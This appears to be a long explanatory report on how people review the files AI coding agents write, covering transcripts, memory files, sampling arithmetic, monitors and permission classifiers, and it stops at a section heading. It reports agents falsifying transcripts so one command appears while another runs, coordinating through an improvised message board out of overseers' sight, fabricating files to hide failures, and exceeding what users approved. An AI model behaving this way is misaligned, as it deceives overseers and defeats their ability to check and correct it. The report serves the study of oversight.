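# Human review of the files AI agents write

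## What agents write to disk and who could read it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. The model acts on the computer through a harness, which is ordinary software that runs its tool calls, stores its files and records its sessions. Well-known harnesses for programming include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot CLI from GitHub. Some of the files an agent leaves behind are what the user asked for, such as code or a report. The rest are by-products: plans, progress notes, temporary scripts, reminders for later sessions, messages to other agents, and a log of the whole run.

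Human review of such a file means that a person opens it, reads enough to judge it, and has the power to act on what it shows. Software teams reviewed work this way long before agents existed, but the work was written by people. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a reviewer could always ask the colleague who made a change why they made it. Once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask, and the reviewer has only the files. There are also a great many of them. Kainan and Hershman cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

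### One coding task, file by file

Kainan and Hershman's running example is the small job of limiting how often anyone can call the part of a program that accepts orders. Suppose a developer gives that job to Claude Code on a laptop.

An agent's session may well begin with a plan. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, looked into how Claude Code's plan mode works and found that a plan is just a text file that the model writes into a plans folder. Plans are one kind of working file, along with the notes, progress lists and temporary scripts that an agent writes to get through a task. They are unusual among working files because somebody may read them closely. In Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, engineers correct the plan until they are happy with it before the agent writes any code.

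Other working files get less attention. The harness keeps a task list and gives the model a scratchpad, a temporary folder for helper scripts, drafts and intermediate results. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the model can create, edit and read files in the scratchpad without asking the user's permission. Microsoft's agent framework, by contrast, requires approval by default for every call to the ordinary file tools, even to read a file, according to the company's guide *Agent Harness* (2026). But the agent decides on its own when to write a memory file.

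The agent then edits the project's code files, runs the tests and submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes through review before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines the change adds to or removes from each file.

The developer might mention that the tests need a local database running and ask the agent to remember it. Claude Code saves that to a memory file, which an agent writes so that later sessions can load it and act on it. The model also saves notes unprompted when it judges they would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic turns this feature on by default in local sessions. At the start of every later conversation, the harness loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory folder's index, and the model opens the longer notes listed there when it needs them. Other memory products work differently. OpenAI's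 *Memories*, for example, describes a feature that turns earlier Codex sessions into local memory files once a user enables it.

An instruction file does a similar job to a memory folder but is usually more visible to colleagues. It contains standing directions that an agent reads at the start of a session, and people, agents or both may write it. A project's instruction file normally sits in the repository next to the code, so colleagues can see when it changes. Claude Code's memory folder is in the user's home directory, outside the repository.

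Our developer's job probably leaves nothing in shared storage, because a single agent on a laptop has no other agents to leave messages for. That changes when many agents run at once and can write to the same server. OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 incident describes how its agents turned an internal store for software packages into an improvised message board.

Throughout the run, the harness also writes a session transcript. It records prompts, tool calls, results and, if the harness keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic lists one transcript file per session, plus separate files for any subagents, which do parts of the work for the main agent. The harness also saves a copy of each file as it was before the agent changed it. Transcripts accumulate quickly. Willison (2025), another developer, had 379 megabytes of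 them in October 2025, and called it "nasty" that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. Codex writes a comparable file for each session, and Moonshot AI's Kimi coding agent writes one for each agent within a session.

With default settings, and Claude Code as the model case for everything except shared storage, the files compare like this:

| File | Who writes it | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Does a later agent read it? | Who can open it there |
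|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code | Model | Project repository | As long as the project keeps it | Yes, when working on the same code | User, code reviewer, deploying organisation |
| Instruction file | People, the model or both | Usually the repository | Until someone changes it | Yes, at the start of a session | User, code reviewer, deploying organisation |
| Plan and task list | Model, using the harness's tools | Harness folder in the user's home directory | 30 days | A resumed session picks up the task list | User; a reviewer only if someone adds the plan to the repository |
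| Scratch files | Model | Temporary folder | As long as the transcript, unless the operating system clears the folder first | Not normally | User |
| Memory file | Model | Harness folder in the user's home directory | Until the user or the model deletes it | Yes, every session loads the index | User |
| Files in shared storage | Model | A server that several agents can write to | Depends on the service | Yes, any agent with access can | Whoever runs the service |
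| Session transcript | Harness | Harness folder in the user's home directory | 30 days | When the user resumes the session | User; the organisation if it collects the files |

The shortest-lived files in the table include the fullest account of what the agent did. The memory file can outlast every transcript of the session that produced it, but a code reviewer would normally never see it.

### The readers

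The user is in the best position to read these files. Everything in the harness folder is plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session Transcripts*, thinks most developers ignore the files until something goes wrong, but this is one blogger's impression and isn't based on a count.

A code reviewer gets the pull request, and its diff contains only the final state of the code, even if the agent tried three approaches and switched a test off and back on. Kainan and Hershman similarly complain that a commit (the saved change that enters the project's history) has no pointer to the session that produced it, so a reviewer who wanted the transcript would not know which one to ask for.

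The deploying organisation, here the developer's employer, holds the repository. It can also set how long its employees' machines keep transcripts, but it would have to collect the transcripts from those machines to read them. Some products send the records off the laptop by design. GitHub syncs session data from Copilot CLI so that users can search their past work from several of its products. With user-scoped queries, each user can search only their own sessions.

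The AI company receives the text behind nearly every row over the network, because the model runs on remote servers and all prompts and outputs travel to and from them. Plans, memory notes and code are all model outputs, so the company receives their text wherever the files are saved. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives the retention periods for Claude Code as of June 2026: 30 days for business customers on standard terms, 30 days for consumers who keep their data out of training, and five years for consumers who allow it. Organisations on the enterprise plan can arrange for zero retention. The transcript file on the laptop is separate, and Anthropic receives it only if the user sends it, for instance by answering yes when a survey asks whether the company may look at the session.

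Outside investigators see only what they are given. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest example so far. OpenAI gave more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, along with about 1,300 transcripts, to staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group. OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from what they published.

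### What a harness records and what a model writes

Suppose the agent in the example finishes by writing "all tests pass" in its progress notes. That claim may be wrong because the model misread the output, ran only some of the tests, or never ran them. When the agent runs a test command, the harness stores the command and its output in the transcript, regardless of what the model later writes about them. Someone who doubts the note can look up the command there.

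This is why investigators want transcripts and why agent-written notes, however tidy, are a poor substitute. But a transcript also contains the agent's chain of thought and replies, and for those parts the harness's record shows only that the model produced the words. If the model wrote "the user wants this test removed" in its reasoning, that claim could be false even though reliable software saved it.

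The harness's own entries can also be unreliable. Claude Code's transcripts sit on the machine where the agent runs its commands, and an agent with the user's file permissions could in principle edit them unless a sandbox or a rule stops it. Kainan and Hershman conclude that a transcript the agent can rewrite does not count as trusted input. They propose keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them, signing them, and linking them to the commit. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, not that the record was complete or true. They work at JFrog, which makes tools for storing software packages, and their paper describes a design but does not report any use of it.

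METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsified passages, all small in scale. So a harness record deserves more trust than a model's note, but how much more depends on whether the agent could tamper with the recording.

Model-written notes also matter because later agents act on them. A mistake in progress notes does no harm if nobody opens them again, but if the same mistake goes into a memory file, every later session on that project may start from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on what agents carry from one session to the next and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving this material than on governing or undoing it. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority, the question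 of what permits a stored item to influence an action.

### Five stages between a file and a decision

Even when a team logs everything, each record must pass through several steps before anyone reads it, and it can stop at any of them.

1. Kept: some system has stored the record and has not yet deleted it.
2. Scanned: software has gone over it. Where that software looks for suspicious transcripts or files, it is a monitor, which may be another AI model or a simpler program.
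3. Flagged: the monitor has marked the record as suspicious.
4. Read by a person: somebody has opened it and read enough to judge it.
5. Acted on: somebody has done something as a result, such as stopping the agent, undoing a change or fixing a permission.

Escalation means passing a flagged record to a person, or to someone with more authority. Some files are read without being flagged or escalated. For example, a reviewer reads the code in a pull request because the team's process requires it.

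Suppose that, while looking for a bug in the order-limiting job, the agent prints a settings file containing a live database password, and the harness writes the password into the transcript. The record is now kept, but if nobody runs a scanner on developers' laptops, it is never scanned. A scanner that looks only for destructive commands would scan the record and flag nothing. A different scanner might flag the password on a Friday night, leaving the alert in a queue. If an engineer opens the alert on Monday, mistakes the password for a dummy one and closes the ticket, a person has read the record but nothing has changed. Someone has acted on the record only when they replace the password. Meanwhile, the pull request looks fine and is merged. If nobody replaces the password, it still works after the harness deletes the transcript at 30 days.

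In practice, people can also read what agents write without acting on it. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about network activity by the company's agents. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

To tell how far each kind of file usually gets through these stages, we need to know coverage, the share of agent activity that a given review process examines at all. A coverage figure has to be for a particular stage, because a company can keep every transcript, scan most of them and have people read almost none.

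## How much a person can read and what a sample can catch

Reading speed limits how much of an agent's record a person can review. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. Reviewers will probably read an agent's transcript more slowly, because it is full of commands, file paths and error messages, and they have to judge it as they read.

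The other unit we need is the token, the chunk of text that models process and AI companies charge for. The arithmetic also depends on several other numbers, and many of them are guesses:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | Brysbaert |
| Careful code review | 400 lines an hour | Assumption |
| Words per token | 0.75 | Assumption, a rule of thumb for English |
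| Transcripts from the 2026 OpenAI incident | 1,300 | METR, rounded |
| Length of each transcript | 2 million tokens | Assumption |
| Short messages from the same incident | 63,000 | Assumption; METR counts over 70,000 messages and files together |
| Time to read a short message | 30 seconds | Assumption |
| Time to judge an ordinary session | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| Working year | 2,000 hours | Assumption |

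### 1,300 transcripts or 63,000 messages

At 2 million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts come to 2.6 billion tokens, or 1.95 billion words. One person reading 238 words a minute would need about 137,000 hours, or 68 working years. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need 54 working years.

The estimate depends most on the guess about transcript length. METR calls each transcript "extremely long" and notes that OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative detail. If the true length were 200,000 tokens, a tenth of the guess, reading everything would still be hopeless, because it would take one person almost seven working years. At 20,000 tokens, a hundredth of the guess and about as long as a very long magazine article, the job would take about 1,400 hours, and 34 people could finish it in a week.

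By contrast, about 13 people could read 63,000 messages in a 40-hour week, at 30 seconds per message and 525 hours in total. Thirty seconds seems fair for a short message, since a person can read 119 words of prose in that time. The agents posted messages by creating directories on a server, and one that METR reprints consists of about thirty words and code names joined by underscores. It takes under ten seconds to read but longer to understand.

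Both sets of records come from the same incident, and the messages contain much of what the agents told each other about their plans. There is too much for a person to read in full, but a person can still read the relevant records if someone knows that they exist and where they are.

A reader can also choose which parts of a transcript to read. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents on 500 real software problems and sorted the steps taken by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into phases. Testing and verification made up 17% of the steps, and final checks, cleanup and the closing summary made up another 10%. A reviewer who only wanted to know whether the tests really passed could start with these steps, but might miss a test that the agent had switched off earlier while editing the code. Bai and colleagues also found that the most expensive runs kept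 reopening and re-editing the same files, so some of a long transcript is repetition that a reader could skim.

### One researcher's agents on one day

Agents also produce a lot of text on days when nothing goes wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, at the list prices that outside customers pay. The median had risen from just over $600 in mid-August, according to the company's September report of the same title. These researchers, who include managers and infrastructure staff in the research organisation, are heavy users by most standards. The data cover most but not all of their agent use.

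To estimate pages of text from dollars spent, we have to separate the model's input from its output. Almost all of the tokens are input, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. The AI company steeply discounts cached input, the part it has already processed and stored. If an agent's conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the agent takes 50 more steps, it uses at least 5 million input tokens, but a person would need to read those 100,000 tokens only once.

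Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, logged one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days. The model read 15.31 billion tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache, and wrote 20.2 million, or about 760 tokens read for every token written.

Let's assume that the OpenAI researcher's agents have the same mix and that all of the spending is on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI was selling in October. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price page, a million tokens cost $1 as cached input, $12.50 as new input written to the cache, and $50 as output. For every million tokens the model reads, the bill is then:

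- $0.99 for 993,000 cached tokens,
- $0.09 for 7,000 new tokens,
- $0.07 for the 1,320 tokens it writes along the way.

This adds up to about $1.15, so $2,400 pays for agents to read roughly 2.1 billion tokens and write 2.8 million. The written tokens come to about 2.1 million words. One person would need 145 hours, or 18 eight-hour days, to read what one researcher's agents write in a day. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, the same calculation gives about 1,400 hours.

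The mix comes from one developer using another company's model, which limits how far we can trust it, but the general pattern holds elsewhere. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) breaks down the bills for 2,848 Claude Code benchmark runs and attributes about 87% of the cost that could be reconstructed to the cache, and only a small share to written output. In a related breakdown, almost three quarters of the cost came from the harness's fixed instructions and tool descriptions, which no reviewer would read more than once.

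But with a different harness, writing can account for most of the bill. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an experimental harness working on short benchmark tasks averaged 20,000 new tokens, 49,000 cached tokens and 17,000 written tokens per task. With that mix at Astra's prices, writing would make up 77% of the bill, and $2,400 would buy 37 million written tokens, which would take one person nearly a full working year to read.

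A rough check against running time favours the lower figure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports from OpenAI's November data that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, or about 46 hours. To write 37 million tokens in that time, an agent would have to produce 226 a second without pausing. Peng and colleagues list 57 to 66 tokens a second for the hosted Claude models they used. The lower estimate works out to only 17 a second, which is believable for an agent that spends part of its time waiting for tests to finish. Because the hours are an average and the dollars a median, this check can rule out little more than extreme estimates.

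Even at 17 tokens a second, a single agent writes about 760 words a minute, three times as fast as a person reads. Infobae reports that two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

Cheaper tokens make the problem worse. On OpenAI's price list, the smaller GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra in every category, so the same budget buys five times as much text. According to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), the version of Astra that OpenAI released on November 17 costs $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. With the same mix as before, $2,400 now buys about 6 million written tokens, or 320 hours of reading.

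These hours don't include reading the files and test results that the agents read, some of which a reviewer needs to check a claim like "all tests pass". A rough measure of this material is the new, uncached input, which in the October estimate is 15 million tokens, or about 770 hours of reading, although this counts some text twice when a stored copy expires.

Code reviewers have less to read. If a tenth of the 2.8 million written tokens ended up in pull requests, at ten tokens a line, they would have about 28,000 lines to review. At 400 lines an hour, that would take one careful reviewer about 70 hours. Both the tenth and the ten tokens a line are guesses, but the estimate would have to be about nine times too high for one person to be able to review a day's code in a working day.

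### Random samples

A reviewer who can't read every record can read a random sample. Call a record bad if the agent did something in it that a reviewer would want to stop or undo. Let *p* be the share of records that are bad, and *s* the chance that a reader who opens a bad record recognises it as bad.

- One randomly chosen record leads to a catch with probability *ps*.
- It leads to no catch with probability 1 − *ps*.
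- If we draw *n* records independently, the chance that none of them leads to a catch is (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

The chance of catching at least one bad record is therefore 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident of a catch, we need (1 − *ps*)^*n* to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*). The top of that fraction is about −3 and, when *ps* is small, the bottom is about −*ps*. So we need roughly 3/(*ps*) records:

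| Share of records that are bad | Records needed if the reader always recognises one | Records needed if the reader recognises half | Reading time in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 hours |

The last row is two and a half years of work for one person, even at 10 minutes a session, which is enough time to read about 2,400 words. Reading a 2-million-token transcript would take 105 hours.

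A more realistic team reads 300 random records a month. If 1 record in 10,000 is bad, the team has about a 3% chance of finding a bad one that month, even if its readers never miss one. So 300 clean records are weak evidence of safety. The team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of records are bad, or fewer than 2% if its readers recognise only half of the bad ones. A company with a million sessions could have thousands of bad ones and still be under that limit.

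Samples work much better for common behaviour. METR drew 30 agent runs at random and found that 9 had taken on work traceable to a single coordinating agent, which was enough to establish that the pattern was widespread. About 7% of transcripts contained falsified passages, so a reader who recognised every falsified transcript would need only 42 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. If the reader recognised one in five, the number would rise to 213. The real rate may be lower still, since the passages were small, the transcripts were enormous, and the agents were trying to make the record look normal.

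So a reader's *s* depends on how long they spend on each record and on whether the agent has hidden anything. If the goal is to catch at least one bad record, a second person should read different records rather than the same ones. Suppose each reader independently recognises half of the bad records. Two people reading the same records will recognise three quarters. The team then needs a third fewer records for the same chance of catching one, but has to read each record twice, so the total reading goes up by a third.

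A sample can catch one bad session and still miss most of the others. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions are bad and a team manages to read 30,000 at random. On average, its sample will contain three of the 100. If all 100 have the same cause, such as a badly written instruction file, three are enough, because the team can fix the file. If they are 100 unrelated accidents, the team still hasn't found the other 97.

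### False alarms

Software can scan all million sessions, so a monitor avoids the problem of sample size, but most of its flags can be false. Suppose that 100 of the sessions are bad, as before, and that the monitor flags 80% of them and also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. This produces 80 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so a person who opens flagged sessions will find something wrong in about one of every 126.

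Because good sessions far outnumber bad ones, reducing false alarms helps the reader much more than raising the catch rate. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions, only one flag in 101 would be real. If the false alarm rate instead fell from 1% to 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false flags, and one flag in 13 or 14 would be real.

Still, the original monitor is far better than no monitor. Bad sessions are almost 80 times as common among its flags as among all sessions. A reader who never misses a bad session would need to read about 376 randomly chosen flags for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 30,000 records picked at random without the monitor. At 10 minutes each, the 376 flags would take about 63 hours, so one person could read them in under two weeks.

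Its effect on the reader's attention is harder to calculate. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite the example of computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They put burnout among staff in security operations centres at 71%. Someone who has just closed 125 harmless flags in a row may well close the next one too, which lowers *s* just when it matters. They also point out that judging an alert can take specialist knowledge. If a bank's agent turns down a customer, the reviewer has to decide whether that was a defensible judgment or discrimination.

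One remedy is to put a second check, which uses more computation, between the monitor and the person. Suppose it passes on 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones. The reader then gets 72 true flags and 500 false ones, so about one in eight is real. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If the second is a similar AI model, it could easily flag the same innocent sessions, which would reduce the gain. Srikumar and Nguyen describe Anthropic using this kind of arrangement to screen model outputs for policy violations. A light check runs on all traffic and a heavier one runs on the small share that looks risky, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

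Neither check can find the 20 bad sessions that the monitor never flagged. They are mixed in with about 990,000 others, and a random sample would need about 150,000 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Reading the riskiest records first

A monitor that scores each session rather than just flagging it lets people start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. Suppose a team can read 1,000 of the million sessions. If it picks them at random, it has less than a 10% chance of including even one of the 100 bad ones. When bad sessions are this rare, even a fairly poor ranking is much better than a random sample. If the ranking puts just five of the 100 in the top 1,000, the team has five chances to notice a problem.

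Random sampling works well when the activity to be caught appears in many records. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams learned to log, for example, one in every 1,000 packets, the small units in which data travels. An attack that sends 10,000 packets will leave about ten in such a log. But an agent might delete a database in a single session, and a one-in-1,000 sample of sessions would miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

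The ranking should also reflect how much damage an agent could do. Srikumar and Nguyen think engineering budgets currently decide what gets monitored, and they want companies to monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. By that standard, a mildly odd session with access to customer records might deserve review before a very odd session in an empty test folder. This sorting is getting harder, though. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. If most agents can do damage, knowing that an agent can act no longer helps a team much in deciding where to look.

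Ranking has a drawback too, because the team learns almost nothing about the other sessions by reading the top 1,000. Failures that the scoring model doesn't detect will rank at the bottom, where nobody will read them. A team could reserve 100 of its 1,000 readings for sessions chosen at random. If all 100 turn out clean, it can rule out an unnoticed failure in more than about 3% of sessions, provided its readers would have recognised it. Rarer failures could still get through, but the team would soon find a common one even if it ranked low.

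### Harm that comes before any reading

A team could solve all of these problems and still read the right record too late. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and the exposure took two hours to catch. A reviewer who read the previous day's riskiest sessions every morning would have found it the next day.

The message board in the OpenAI incident grew faster than one person could read. METR found that within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined and sent more than a thousand messages. At 30 seconds each, reading those would take one person a full working day. At that pace, keeping up with the 63,000 messages sent over the roughly five days METR studied would have taken more than four people reading around the clock, and more at the peak on July 11. Thirteen people could have read the whole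 board in a working week, but the attack on Hugging Face would have been over by then.

Queues add to the delay. If the million sessions in the false-alarm example were one day's work at a large company, the monitor would produce about 10,000 flags a day, and reading them all would take 210 people working full time. A team of 20 could read only 960 a day. Reading the highest scores first would keep the most urgent cases from waiting, but the backlog would still grow by more than 9,000 flags every day.

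A person can prevent harm that takes minutes only if the agent has to stop and wait for them, or if something automatic stops it first. Some people conclude that instead of monitoring agents, companies should restrict what they can reach, for example by sandboxing them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter, but reply that these work only against failures somebody has predicted. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the message board emerged anyway.

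## What users and code reviewers check

Programming harnesses can make an agent stop and wait for a person by showing a permission prompt. Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, was to ask before every file write and every shell command. The prompt is the earliest of five points at which the person running an agent may see what it writes:

| Where the person looks | What it shows | What it leaves out |
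|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One command or file edit, before it happens | How the action fits into the task; often, the contents of a script that the command starts |
| Live display | The agent's steps as it takes them, sometimes with its plan and reasoning | Whatever scrolls past while the person is doing something else |
| Diff | Changed lines in the project's files | Files outside the repository, commands the agent ran, attempts it gave up on |
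| Pull request | The diff, a description and usually test results | The same things as the diff |
| Final summary | The model's account of its own work | Whatever the model forgot, misread or hid |

Some files usually bypass all five. In the order-limiting job, suppose the agent writes a temporary script that sends the program a thousand fake orders, then saves a memory note about the result. Both files and the session transcript are outside the repository, so none of them appears in the diff or the pull request. There may be no permission prompt either, unless the product requires people to approve memory entries. A user might notice the script or the note on the live display, but would otherwise have to go looking for them. If the agent had saved its notes in the project folder, they would appear in the diff, unless the project's version-control settings exclude them.

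The final summary is the easiest of the five to read and the least reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid a failure by fabricating files or by quietly replacing a source they couldn't reach.

### Approving prompts by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

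Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the sampling table above, a poor reader was assumed to recognise half of the bad records, which looks too high for this kind of review. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers may look harder when their own database is at stake. Anthropic was also about to launch a replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in the result.

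Many users no longer see most permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any Python or Node script, which is almost as permissive because the agent can put any command in a script. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The habit seems to grow with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy.

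Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design, but it suggests that they read the plan. A plan also requires only one decision about the whole job, while permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds in a day.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set another default. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over most of the approvals. Anthropic describes three routes for an agent's actions:

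- Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check, because it can't change anything.
- Writing and editing files inside the project also goes ahead without a check, on the grounds that people can review those changes through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower one reasons about anything the first flags. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does, whereas a person asked to approve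 the run may see only the command that starts it.

The classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment than the testers did. It blocked 89%, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed another 110. The classifier's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode did less well on subtler cases, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" probably hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic concedes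 that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

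In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But edits to the project's own files trigger neither a prompt nor the classifier, so protection depends on somebody reading the diff.

### How developers read the results

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve used agents every day. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing what it produced.

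Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers had broken their work into small tasks that finished quickly. The developers usually noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

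Developers gave the most attention to reviewing the finished work, but how closely they reviewed it depended on what was at stake. One developer on a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers found the agent's code harder to read than their own, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the problem.

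To cope, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to check it.

The second is reasonable if the tests are good, and several developers made that condition themselves. One said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. The fourth is harder to defend. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit." They may not have been able to judge what they read. Another developer ran the same request through two agents and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed. That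 helps only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

We can't tell from the study how common these habits are. It covers 17 people, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, and it relies on what they said they did. They were experienced developers at well-funded companies, so less experienced users may well check less. The interviews are also more than a year old, and may not reflect the work of developers who leave an agent running for hours instead of giving it a small task and waiting.

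### A correct number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case that a check of the final output would have missed. It draws on fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent's answers fell within the permitted margin.

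When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with different flies the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer. The benchmark's automatic check had the same weakness as a developer's tests, because it evaluated only the result.

Passi and Singh call this kind of review post-hoc auditing, and they distinguish it from real-time monitoring and steering. Auditing can reconstruct the agents' method, but it takes time. They describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The answer was two cities, and the log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

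Passi and Singh's example of monitoring is a plot of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't rise and fall in turn, the analysis has gone wrong. The lead researcher could check this at a glance without reading the agent's log. Some errors don't show up in the plot, though. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as real-time monitoring, but the team examined its agents' outputs and logs after each run instead of watching them continuously. The example is therefore better evidence about what a person should look for than about whether anyone can stop an agent in time.

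Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team argued over how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to make more of its own choices, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. With a long prompt, the scientists worried that they were handing it the solution, and they couldn't expect other users to write out every step. In everyday work, handing over the solution is the lesser concern, because a scientist who wants a correct analysis has no reason to hide the method from the agent, though they have limited time to write it down.

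This was one laboratory, and its staff studied agents professionally. Most people who use an agent to analyse data won't have a colleague whose job is to check whether it used the right data.

### Code review after output doubled

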